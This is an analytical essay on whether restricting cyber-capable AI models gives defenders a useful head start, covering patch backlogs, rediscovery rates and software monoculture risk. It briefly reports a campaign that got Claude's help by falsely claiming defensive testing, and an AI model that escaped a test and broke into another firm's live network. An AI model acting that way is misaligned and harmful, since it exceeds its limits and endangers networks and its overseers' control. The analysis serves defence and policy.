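Stamos's April guess that open models would catch up in about six months looks accurate so far, though it was about finding bugs and AISI tested attacks on networks. If matching Mythos 5 also means matching the older Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing members had about six and a half months between getting access and Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. Staggered admission gave later users a shorter head start. The 150 organisations that joined in June had less than five months, and an independent researcher who got access when Anthropic opened Mythos models to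 individuals on 6 October had at most 18 days.

Officials and developers both say time is short. The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in "months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The signatories sell the tools they recommend, but AISI's measurements support their view of the timing.

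The lag before an open-weight equivalent appears has stayed within a fairly narrow range, while the capability of these models has grown. If a lag of four to seven months holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, an open-weight equivalent will appear between March and June 2027. Attackers could then download a model able to break into a network like Zero Energy, and they could remove any safeguards it had.

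### What attackers have actually used

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The group had told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Refusals are a weak barrier against such lies, which is one reason developers now check who the user is.

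The evidence from 2026 is thinner. According to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI tools against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August. It also cites a July incident in which an AI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's live network, but that was an accident and involved no attacker. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and wants the US to speed up its offensive cyber work, so it has reasons to favour alarming interpretations.

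So many critical flaws were disclosed in October that people began calling it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considered whether AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise, but his best guess was that most of the activity was defenders rushing to find and patch flaws. A suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance came in the same weeks, but Lambert noted that the industry had a long history of hacks before AI. Neither event shows that attackers used an open-weight model, and a successful programme of finding flaws would also produce many disclosures in one month.

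A common objection to restriction is that serious attackers would not use a monitored model anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI can log requests, close accounts and pass what they learn to the police, but they can't do this when a model runs on the attacker's own machine. If careful attackers already prefer open models, then N consists mostly of careless ones. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had become good enough to make withholding Mythos pointless.

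The July tests suggest that Uren's argument was premature. Open models were then good enough to attack a neglected network, but they were far behind on exploits. By December the argument was much stronger for Mythos 5's June level of skill, though it still failed for GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The 2025 campaign also counts against the objection, because a state-backed group with every reason to hide chose a monitored model, presumably because Claude was better than anything it could run privately. Attackers should be more willing to accept monitoring when the monitored model offers a larger advantage. Restriction withholds the most when a closed model is far ahead, which is also when attackers have the best reason to tolerate monitoring. If open models are nearly as good, attackers can switch to them, and restriction does little to hinder them.

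One case can't show how common this is. Anthropic found the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own model, but a group using downloaded weights would have left no such record with any developer. Known cases will therefore overstate how often attackers choose monitored models, by an amount nobody can measure yet. Restriction also stops a developer from watching the attackers it shuts out completely, and the same bias makes this drawback harder to see.

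## Fixing shared software first, and where patching stalls

A head start of four to seven months helps only if defenders use it to fix software before attackers get an equally capable model. Supporters of restricted access want infrastructure firms to get the models first because one fix by a vendor can protect every customer.

How much customers have to do depends on the product. A cloud provider that repairs its own servers protects its customers without their having to do anything, and browsers usually update themselves. Repairs to a library, which is code that other programs include, spread more slowly because every product that contains it needs its own update. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic described a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that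 looked entirely genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed it, but devices whose manufacturers no longer issue updates will remain vulnerable.

The partners themselves counted most of the ten thousand serious flaws that they and Anthropic found in the first weeks, and Anthropic gave few details because many of the flaws had no patch yet. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is more useful than Cloudflare's because it counts repairs.

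Large vendors were soon releasing far more patches. Oracle patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft fixed a record 622 the same month and credited AI discovery for the increase. These totals don't separate flaws that firms found with restricted models from those found in other ways.

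### Anthropic's open-source record

Open-source software is harder to fix, because much of it depends on volunteers and no single company is responsible for it. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
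| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The number of flaws drops most at the first stage, where six outside firms reproduce the candidates, judge their severity and write the reports. By November, the firms had reviewed about one in six candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Thousands of the confirmed flaws had still not gone to maintainers, in many cases because Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them.

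Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this review to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. It sent the other 1,862 after an outside firm had confirmed them. That left about 28,000 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the reports and released fixes for 12%. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the fix comes out, whether or not anyone has installed it.

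As of May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found it weird that almost nothing had been patched, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

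Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) is evidence against that last point. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five other models on two of the flaws Anthropic had described, and none found either without very revealing hints. But two flaws are a small sample, and Anthropic had picked them as showpieces.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the customary 90 days, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the rest were overloaded. The first reason has become much weaker. Anthropic had sent at least 1,129 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes in the November record were for those reports, 500 would have been open for more than five months.

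To reduce the secrecy, Anthropic now also publishes a ledger of 7,349 findings, each listed as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic therefore can't quietly rewrite a finding later, but outsiders still can't judge how serious an unpublished flaw is.

### Why vendors are faster than volunteers

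Anthropic reports that companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to their owning the code. A company can assign staff to a flaw as soon as it finds one. An open-source maintainer, often unpaid, must first check whether a stranger's report is correct.

Checking a patch also takes skill. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, describes a test in which AI agents wrote patches for 63 real software crashes. The best set-up repaired about 71% of them correctly, but around 20% of its patches were wrong even though they passed every automated check. Some of the bad patches changed how the program normally behaved, and others stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might enlarge an overflowing buffer without correcting the miscalculation that made it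 overflow.

Someone who knows what the code is meant to do can catch such mistakes, and the Internet Governance Project argues that this knowledge is the Glasswing partners' main contribution. Apple can judge a change to macOS in a way no outsider can. This is a good argument for giving a model to the vendor first, though it weakens as models get better at checking patches. The test dates from the spring or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer of these errors.

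Meanwhile the volunteers' workload has grown. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, on the private list that receives security reports about the kernel, the core of the operating system. By April 2026 the list was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers. Some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

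Another approach is to send the fix along with the report. In a project OpenAI paid for in June, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check each finding by hand, remove duplicates and write patches that suit the maintainers. The first week produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes that a maintainer can accept) and 51 written-up issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). That took dozens of engineers, and giving the same attention to the 680 projects in Anthropic's record would take about 36 times as many.

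### How much a head start can fix

Let T be the length of the head start and t the average time from a report to a fix. Suppose that maintainers are equally likely to fix any open flaw in any given month. The number of open flaws then shrinks by the same proportion every month, and the share fixed by the end of the head start is:

$$\text{share fixed} = 1 - e^{-T/t}$$

With a six-month head start, a vendor that takes three months on average to fix a flaw fixes 86% of its flaws, while a volunteer project that takes 24 months fixes 22%. The share depends only on the ratio of the head start to the average repair time, so halving the project's repair time to 12 months raises its share to 39%, the same as doubling the head start to a year. Paying engineers to help maintainers can therefore substitute for months of restriction, and a developer has more control over that spending than over when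 a rival releases an equally capable model.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If that held for every report, maintainers would fix practically all of them within six months. The November record rules this out, so the average almost certainly covers only finished fixes. By that measure, a project that patches one flaw in two weeks and never patches nine others would still average two weeks.

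The November figures allow a rough estimate of t for open-source software. On the most favourable reading, all 629 fixes came from the 1,129 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May. Maintainers would then have fixed 56% of that group in a little over five months, which puts t at about six and a half months. If Anthropic instead sent its reports at a steady pace from April, the average report was about three and a half months old in November. Since 12% of reports had been fixed, t would be about 26 months. Under these two estimates, maintainers would fix between 21% and 60% of the reported flaws during a six-month head start. The true share could be somewhat higher, since some open reports are mistaken and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

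Customers also have to install the patch. If installation takes a further s months on average, the share of flaws that a typical user is protected from is:

$$\text{share protected} = 1 - \frac{t\,e^{-T/t} - s\,e^{-T/s}}{t - s}$$

If s is two months, roughly the time organisations take to repair serious web flaws, the vendor's figure falls from 86% to 69% and the volunteer project's from 22% to 15%. A cloud provider that patches its own servers has an s close to zero, so it keeps nearly all the benefit.

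### The flaws that stay open

On 2 November, maintainers had not patched 4,458 of the flaws reported to them. Each remains a way into some program until it is patched, even after the head start ends. An attacker may find one by searching the same code, or may steal the list.

The best-known estimate of how often outsiders rediscover a secret flaw comes from Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stock. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was 40%. Applied to Anthropic's open reports, the yearly rate gives:

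$$4{,}458 \times 0.057 \approx 254 \text{ rediscoveries a year}$$

That rate counts flaws that became public, but the greater danger is an attacker who finds one and keeps quiet, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out. Other studies found higher rates. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited an outside finder. At least two people had independently reported 14 of them (7.7%) before Microsoft finished the patch. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found duplicates for 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. In both products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

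All these rates date from before AI did much of the searching, and they are probably too low now. Ozment had already named similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery, and many people now run the same few models on the same code. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained in May of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The project has added a warning to its documentation that several researchers often find the same AI-discovered bug on the same day. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once.

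| Source | What it measured | Rate | Applied to 4,458 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Public disclosure by others within a year | 5.7% | 254 |
| Ozment | Second report while Microsoft wrote the patch | 7.7% | 343 |
| Herr and colleagues | Duplicate report in vendors' records | 12.7% | 566 |
| Bagnall | More than one report of a valid Samba bug | About 33% | About 1,500 |

The rows cover different lengths of time, and the last is one developer's impression of one project. Even so, 254 is hard to defend as the best guess for 2026.

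Repeated scans suggest that two people using the same AI model will both find the familiar flaws in a piece of code but may well miss each other's unusual ones. Tal, Kloos and colleagues scanned the same JavaScript code repeatedly with AI models. Claude reported 158 flaws that a conventional scanner also flagged, and 134 of them turned up in all five runs. Of Claude's 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run, though some of those were probably mistakes.

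The estimate could instead be too high, because the 3,225 reports that skipped outside review may include false positives, reports of flaws that aren't real. If half of them were wrong, the open stock would be about 2,850 and the RAND rate would give 162 rediscoveries a year. Maintainers also decline to fix some real flaws because no attacker could reach them. But the stock of 4,458 leaves out any real flaws among the candidates that Anthropic has not reported, and an attacker can find those just as easily.

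Attackers exploit only a small fraction of known flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck identified in the first half of 2026. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. If that rate also held for the 254 rediscovered flaws, attackers would exploit about three a year. As CyberScoop notes, the strongest models were running for only part of that period, so the rate may rise. The systemic risk depends mostly on which three they exploit, since one could be as widespread as Copy Fail.

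### Does finding flaws use them up?

Twenty years ago security researchers were already arguing about whether it was worth looking for flaws at all. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagined someone who discovers a flaw and must decide whether to tell the vendor. Telling the vendor leads to a patch, and attackers then go after everyone who hasn't installed it, at a cost of C_pub. If the finder says nothing, there may be no cost at all. But with probability p an attacker finds the flaw too, exploits it secretly at a cost of C_priv, and the public cost follows when the flaw comes to light. Telling the vendor is the better choice only if:

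$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If attackers have a 5.7% chance of finding the same flaw as defenders, disclosing it is worthwhile only if the secret attacks would do more than 16 times as much damage as the public ones. If the chance is one in three, they need to do only twice as much. The case for fixing flaws is stronger the more often attackers and defenders find the same ones.

Rescorla thought p was small because software seemed to contain so many flaws that two searchers would seldom find the same one. The data also didn't rule out that people kept finding flaws at the same rate for years. If so, finding and fixing them hardly reduced the number left.

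The evidence since then mostly points the other way. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD through 7.5 years and 15 versions. They found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the code when the study began, and strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports about this old code was falling. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, although today's developers don't necessarily write safer code. The duplicates that Herr and colleagues counted also support this view, because overlap suggests a limited supply of vulnerabilities.

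The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of the total number of flaws. If two teams each find 100 flaws and five are the same, there are about 100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000 in total. If 33 are the same, there are only about 300. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is not true when both teams use the same model. The estimate then covers only the flaws that model can find. One kind of searcher can miss flaws that another finds, as when Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD after people had searched it carefully for decades.

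Restricted access can still work if finding flaws depletes only the supply that a given model can find. It is meant to let defenders fix the flaws that attackers would find once they have an equally capable model, and a search with the restricted model finds roughly those flaws. Attackers with a better model would find more, so defenders would have to repeat the search with each new generation of models.

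Developers also keep adding flaws in new code, and defenders with early access can sometimes catch these almost immediately. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says its researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and that three were found and fixed within days of being introduced. It also describes a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Teams then withdrew five of the six entries registered against Firefox. Several teams had probably been relying on that flaw, so one patch blocked all of their attacks.

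### What a patch gives away

Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, as the FreeBSD and Firefox exploits demonstrated. AI therefore raises two terms in Rescorla's formula: p, the chance that someone else finds the flaw, and C_pub, the damage from attacks after disclosure. This makes fixing a flaw both more urgent and more dangerous. A cloud provider that repairs its own service avoids most of this danger because it doesn't have to release a patch or wait for customers to install one.

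Defenders used to benefit from several delays, which the ESRB calls time buffers. They had the 90 days for preparing a patch, and attackers needed time to write an exploit and then adapt it to a particular organisation. According to the ESRB's July report, the newest models can reportedly shorten this sequence to much less than a day.

Suppose a bank needs five days to test and install an update. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit from the patch, the bank finishes nine days before they do. If they need eight hours, as Calif did with Claude, the bank is exposed for four days and 16 hours. Halving the five days still leaves it exposed for more than two days, and hurried testing makes a faulty update more likely. The ESRB calls such periods of exposure "unpatchable time windows".

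The number of patches makes the delay worse. Banks normally assess each vulnerability separately, fix the most dangerous first and leave minor ones for later. The ESRB warns that a large number of serious flaws would overload this process, and that attackers could meanwhile chain several minor flaws into one serious attack. In its May update, Anthropic told organisations to install patches faster and rely more on protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as multi-factor login and detailed logs.

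Releasing a fix everywhere at once is more useful than keeping the flaw secret for longer. Secrecy can't restore the lost time, since other people with similar tools may already have found the flaw. Bagnall argues for coordinated fixes because language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. When many products share the same code, the first vendor to publish a fix shows attackers how to break into the other products.

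## Software monoculture: when one flaw reaches everyone

A single repair by an infrastructure firm can protect everyone who runs its code, but a flaw the firm misses exposes them all. Security specialists have debated since 2003 how dangerous it is for so many organisations to run the same software.

### The argument against Windows

In September 2003 seven of these specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The report argued that the dominance of Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on most of the world's personal computers, was itself a security risk. Its publisher, a trade association, had an interest in this conclusion because its members included Microsoft's competitors. The lead author, Dan Geer, lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

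Geer repeated the core of the argument that year in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a magazine exchange. The case rests on five premises:

1. Advanced societies depend on connected computers, so losing enough of them at once is a national danger.
2. An attack can spread by itself, because each computer it takes over can attack others.
3. It spreads most easily when the computers are alike, since one exploit then works on all of them.
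4. Most of the world's computers run Windows and so have the same flaws.
5. Customers can't easily leave, because Microsoft ties them to its platform.

Geer and colleagues concluded that governments should step in, for example by barring any single operating system from running on more than half of the computers in a critical industry.

The premise about Windows is the most outdated. Phones and servers now mostly run other systems, but each of those markets has its own dominant software, as Copy Fail showed for Linux servers.

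Geer set aside single points of failure, such as the US central bank's Fedwire payment system, because their owners can pay to defend and duplicate them. The monoculture argument is about ordinary computers that fail in large numbers because they are alike.

An attack spreads more easily when more computers share the flaw it exploits. Suppose each infected computer attacks 20 others before someone stops it, and a share *s* of all computers has the flaw. Each infected computer then infects 20 × *s* others, so the attack grows only if *s* is above 5%. In *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security*, a debate with Microsoft's Scott Charney, Geer (2004) compared this to vaccination, where protecting enough people protects the rest.

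Patching also lowers the share of vulnerable computers, but slowly. Geer cited a finding by the scanning company Qualys that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems in each fixed period. At that rate, getting down to 5% takes three periods if 40% of computers start with the flaw, but only one if 10% do. Diversity and early patching can therefore partly replace each other, and a population with little diversity needs a longer head start on patching.

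### What sharing a platform does to losses

Suppose 1,000 firms all run on one platform that has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and its failure takes down every firm. On average, 20 firms fail a year, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140. If the firms are instead split evenly over ten platforms that fail independently, each with the same 2% chance, the average is still 20 but the standard deviation falls to 44.

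Next, suppose the owner of the single platform gets early access to a cyber-capable model and fixes enough flaws to cut its annual chance of failure to 0.5%. The average number of firms that fail each year falls by three quarters, to 5. But all 1,000 still fail together in one year out of 200, on average. Whether this hardened platform is better than ten unhardened ones depends on how much worse one huge failure is than several smaller ones.

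Harm grows faster than the number of simultaneous failures partly because repair capacity is limited. In *Correlated failures, diversification, and information security risk management*, Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011) model a company network as a queue, in which computers that share software break together and then wait for repair. Suppose a team can repair ten computers a day. If 100 computers break on separate occasions, each is down for a tenth of a day, for a total of 10 computer-days. If all 100 break at once, the last one is down for ten days and the total is 505 computer-days. Downtime grows roughly with the square of the number of computers that fail together, and the same would happen to firms waiting for the same few specialists.

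So let the harm in a year be the square of the number of firms that fail. The average harm is then:

| Arrangement | Average firms failing | Standard deviation | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform, 2% | 20 | 140 | 20,000 |
| Three platforms, 2% each | 20 | 81 | 6,930 |
| Ten platforms, 2% each | 20 | 44 | 2,360 |
| One hardened platform, 0.5% | 5 | 71 | 5,000 |
| Ten hardened platforms, 0.5% each | 5 | 22 | 520 |

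On this measure, ten unhardened platforms cause less than half as much harm as the single hardened one. To match them, early access would have to cut the single platform's chance of failure eightfold, to about 0.24%, rather than fourfold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of firms hit at once. If harm grew only in proportion to that number, the hardened platform would do less harm, 5 against 20. The two options do equal harm when losing 1,000 firms at once is about 44 times as harmful as losing 100. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it surely differs between types of software, such as payroll and payments.

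Ten equal platforms are also hard to find. Bradner (2004), in *Just how is this news*, calculated that ten vendors sharing no code would leave only about 10% of computers open to any one flaw, but thought the market had hardly more than three. With three unhardened platforms the harm is 6,930, which is more than with the hardened monoculture. Diversity does less harm only with at least five equal, independent platforms.

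Real market shares aren't equal either. If platform i serves a share sᵢ of the firms and every platform has the same chance p of failing, the average harm is:

$$E[N^2] = 1{,}000^2\left(p^2 + p(1-p)\sum_i s_i^2\right)$$

Competition regulators measure market concentration by the sum of squared shares. Suppose 70% of firms use one platform and 10% use each of three others. The sum is 0.52, so the harm is slightly greater (10,590) than with two equal platforms (10,200).

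This uneven market is the most realistic setting for restricted access. If early access hardens only the leader to 0.5%, the harm falls from 10,590 to about 3,120. If every firm then moves to the leader, the harm rises to 5,000, which undoes only about a quarter of the gain. Hardening all the competitors would be far better than either outcome. Project Glasswing did some of this by admitting rival operating-system makers together at launch.

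### Shared parts and shared enemies

Different platforms often contain some of the same code. Suppose all ten use the same encryption library, and a flaw in it has a 0.3% chance each year of taking all ten down, or about once in 330 years. The harm from the ten unhardened platforms then rises from 2,360 to about 5,350, slightly more than the harm from the hardened single platform, so diversity no longer has an advantage.

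That comparison assumes the single platform's 0.5% covers every component inside it. If the platform relies on the same library and its owner can't fix the flaws there, its harm rises to about 7,990, and the ten platforms again have the lower total. With ten platforms, removing the library's risk would cut the harm from 5,350 to 2,360, while hardening all ten and leaving the library alone would cut it only to 3,520. This is a strong reason to give access and engineers to the maintainers of common libraries such as wolfSSL, as well as to the big platform vendors.

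Platforms that share no code can still fail together if the same attackers can break into all of them. Suppose each platform still has a 2% average chance of failure, but failures happen only in the one year in ten when attackers have a new tool, and each platform's chance of failure that year is 20%. The harm from ten platforms is then 5,600, even with no common library. Restriction is meant to prevent such years. Supporters of diversity therefore have some reason to want the strongest models kept from attackers, because separate platforms offer less protection once one tool can break into them all.

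### Who can insure against it

An insurer covering these 1,000 firms has to prepare for the worst year as well as the average one. If all of them use one unhardened platform, it needs enough money to pay all 1,000, or it will go bankrupt about one year in 50. If they use ten independent platforms, enough money to pay 200 firms would run out less than once in 1,000 years. Average claims are the same in both cases, but with a single platform the insurer has to hold five times as much capital and charge for it.

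*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes internal correlation, where many systems inside one firm fail together, from global correlation, where many firms fail together. An attack by a dishonest employee has high internal but low global correlation, since it can ruin one firm without affecting others. High internal correlation makes a firm more willing to buy insurance, while high global correlation makes insurers charge more.

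*On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) uses the correlation of failures within a firm and across firms to work out when a market for cyber-insurance can exist. The failure of a platform that a thousand firms rely on completely is close to the worst combination, because every firm wants cover and the insurer can't spread the loss. Governments or the firms themselves would then bear much of it.

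Evidence on the size of these correlations was mostly anecdotal, so Böhme and Kataria made rough estimates from honeynets, networks of decoy computers that record attacks. Decoys show how often attacks arrive together, but not how often they would have succeeded or what they would have cost.

More recently, CyberCube, a company that models disasters for insurers, estimated in *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* that better security could cut losses from extreme events by up to 57% and diversification could cut them by up to 42%. These are best cases from a vendor's own model, so the difference between them means little, but they suggest that neither measure makes the other unnecessary.

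### The case for standardising

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, later decided that its argument had serious gaps. In *Software Monoculture*, he pointed out that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Two computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. The security specialist Marcus Ranum had made the same point in 2003, and Geer replied that a monoculture doesn't require identical computers, only enough computers with a shared weakness for an attack to spread widely.

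The Storm figures greatly weaken the worst case in the loss model. If a failure takes down only 1% of a platform's customers, the modeled harm is 10,000 times smaller than if it takes down all of them. But local differences don't help much when the platform itself stops, as in a large cloud outage, because everyone who rents it loses service. These differences may also protect computers less than they did in 2010, when Schneier was writing, because attackers then had to adapt an exploit to each network by hand, and the newest models can shorten that work.

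Schneier also objected to the cost of running two operating systems, since a company needs experts in both. He argued that one system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by ordinary administrators. He also thought that two systems were little better than one, compared with the hundreds of varieties that make crops diverse. In the loss model, two equal platforms result in half as much harm as one, but still far more than ten would.

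Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft, replying to Geer in *Monoculture*, compared a company's computers to an airline's fleet. An airline standardises its aircraft to save money rather than buying many types in case a design fault grounds one of them. That is sensible for one airline, but if every airline flew the same type, a design fault would stop air travel.

Monocultures persist because what suits one buyer differs from what suits everyone. In CACM's *Inside Risks Columns, 2004* (2004), the computer scientist Mark Stamp called this a "tragedy of the (security) commons". The internet would be safer with more variety, but each buyer does better with the popular product, which is easier to get help with. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that a firm will buy too much identical software if it counts the benefits of compatibility but ignores the risk that identical systems will fail together.

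Stamp mostly favoured software diversity. He cited Blaster, a worm that infected more than 1.4 million Windows computers in under a month in 2003, and argued that more variety would have left it fewer targets. He also doubted that holding software vendors liable for flaws would help, since it might favour the richest companies and so reduce variety. Restricting access to cyber-capable AI could reduce variety in the same way, because it also favours firms that are already large.

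### What an air force should buy

The US Air Force faced the choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, of Cornell University, ran a workshop of experts on the security risks. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorted the attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit:

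- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how someone set up a computer. A monoculture helps here, because experts can design one safe set-up and copy it everywhere.
- **Technology attacks** exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because one exploit works on every machine.
- **Trust attacks** use one compromised computer to get into others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can choose the weakest of many different systems as a way in.

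Running more kinds of system can greatly increase an attacker's chance of getting in. If a company's network contains ten kinds of system, each with an independent 2% chance of a usable flaw, an attacker has about an 18% chance of finding at least one way in, compared with 2% if the network has only one kind.

The experts believed that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, though they had no data to confirm this. They advised the Air Force to go ahead with the standard desktop, but expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software once the configuration mistakes were fixed. A cyber-capable model makes such flaws easier to find, so their advice to guard against attacks on them now matters more.

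One proposed guard was artificial diversity, in which a tool makes each copy of a program slightly different without changing what it does. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so exploits that relied on fixed addresses usually failed. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture with this protection was a sensible defence.

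Artificial diversity is an attractive compromise because customers can keep one familiar product. But randomisation only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and researchers had defeated some versions of it by 2007. It also tends to turn a break-in into a crash. A crash is much better than a stolen password file, but if the same failed attack crashes every bank's payment software at once, payments still stop. Artificial diversity therefore reduces systemic risk less than a second system that keeps working.

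Most of the disagreement about standardising software disappears once the scale is clear. Standardising usually makes sense within one organisation because it reduces mistakes and ways for attackers to get in. Across a whole economy, it is better for different organisations to standardise on different software. Restricting access to cyber-capable AI harms this diversity if it persuades everyone to choose the same platform, but not if it strengthens several competing ones.

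### Do different programs fail independently?

The loss model rests on the assumption that its ten platforms are independent. Engineers have tested a version of that assumption since the 1980s because N-version programming, a way of making software more reliable, depends on it. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. If the teams make different mistakes, the other versions outvote each error.

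In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working from the same specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million randomly generated inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

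At least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if the versions had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to particular faults. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake because part of the problem was hard. Others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same awkward inputs. Using separate teams therefore doesn't guarantee that their programs will fail independently, because the difficulty lies partly in the task itself.

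Supporters of N-version programming criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of these critics had misdescribed it. After another large experiment, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) still called the correlation between faults a debatable topic.

If joint failures among the ten platforms were also ten times as common as independence implies, the average harm would be 5,600, the same as in the example where all the risk falls in one year in ten. The hardened single platform would then be slightly better. But the factor of ten comes from one small program and doesn't carry over to entire operating systems. For security, the experiment may even overstate joint failures, since two programs that give wrong answers to the same input aren't necessarily vulnerable to the same exploit.

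Rare disasters are almost impossible to measure directly. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Likewise, if two of the platforms each fail independently in 2% of years, both will fail in the same year about once in 2,500 years, so nobody can wait long enough to check whether their failures are independent.

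In 2011 Miguel Garcia and colleagues counted the flaws that 11 operating systems had in common, using about 15 years of records from the US government's public vulnerability database. Several of the combinations they examined shared few flaws, which is good evidence that carefully choosing different systems reduces shared weaknesses. Systems with a common ancestor share more flaws. The study covers only flaws that someone had found and reported, and it predates the use of AI to search for them.

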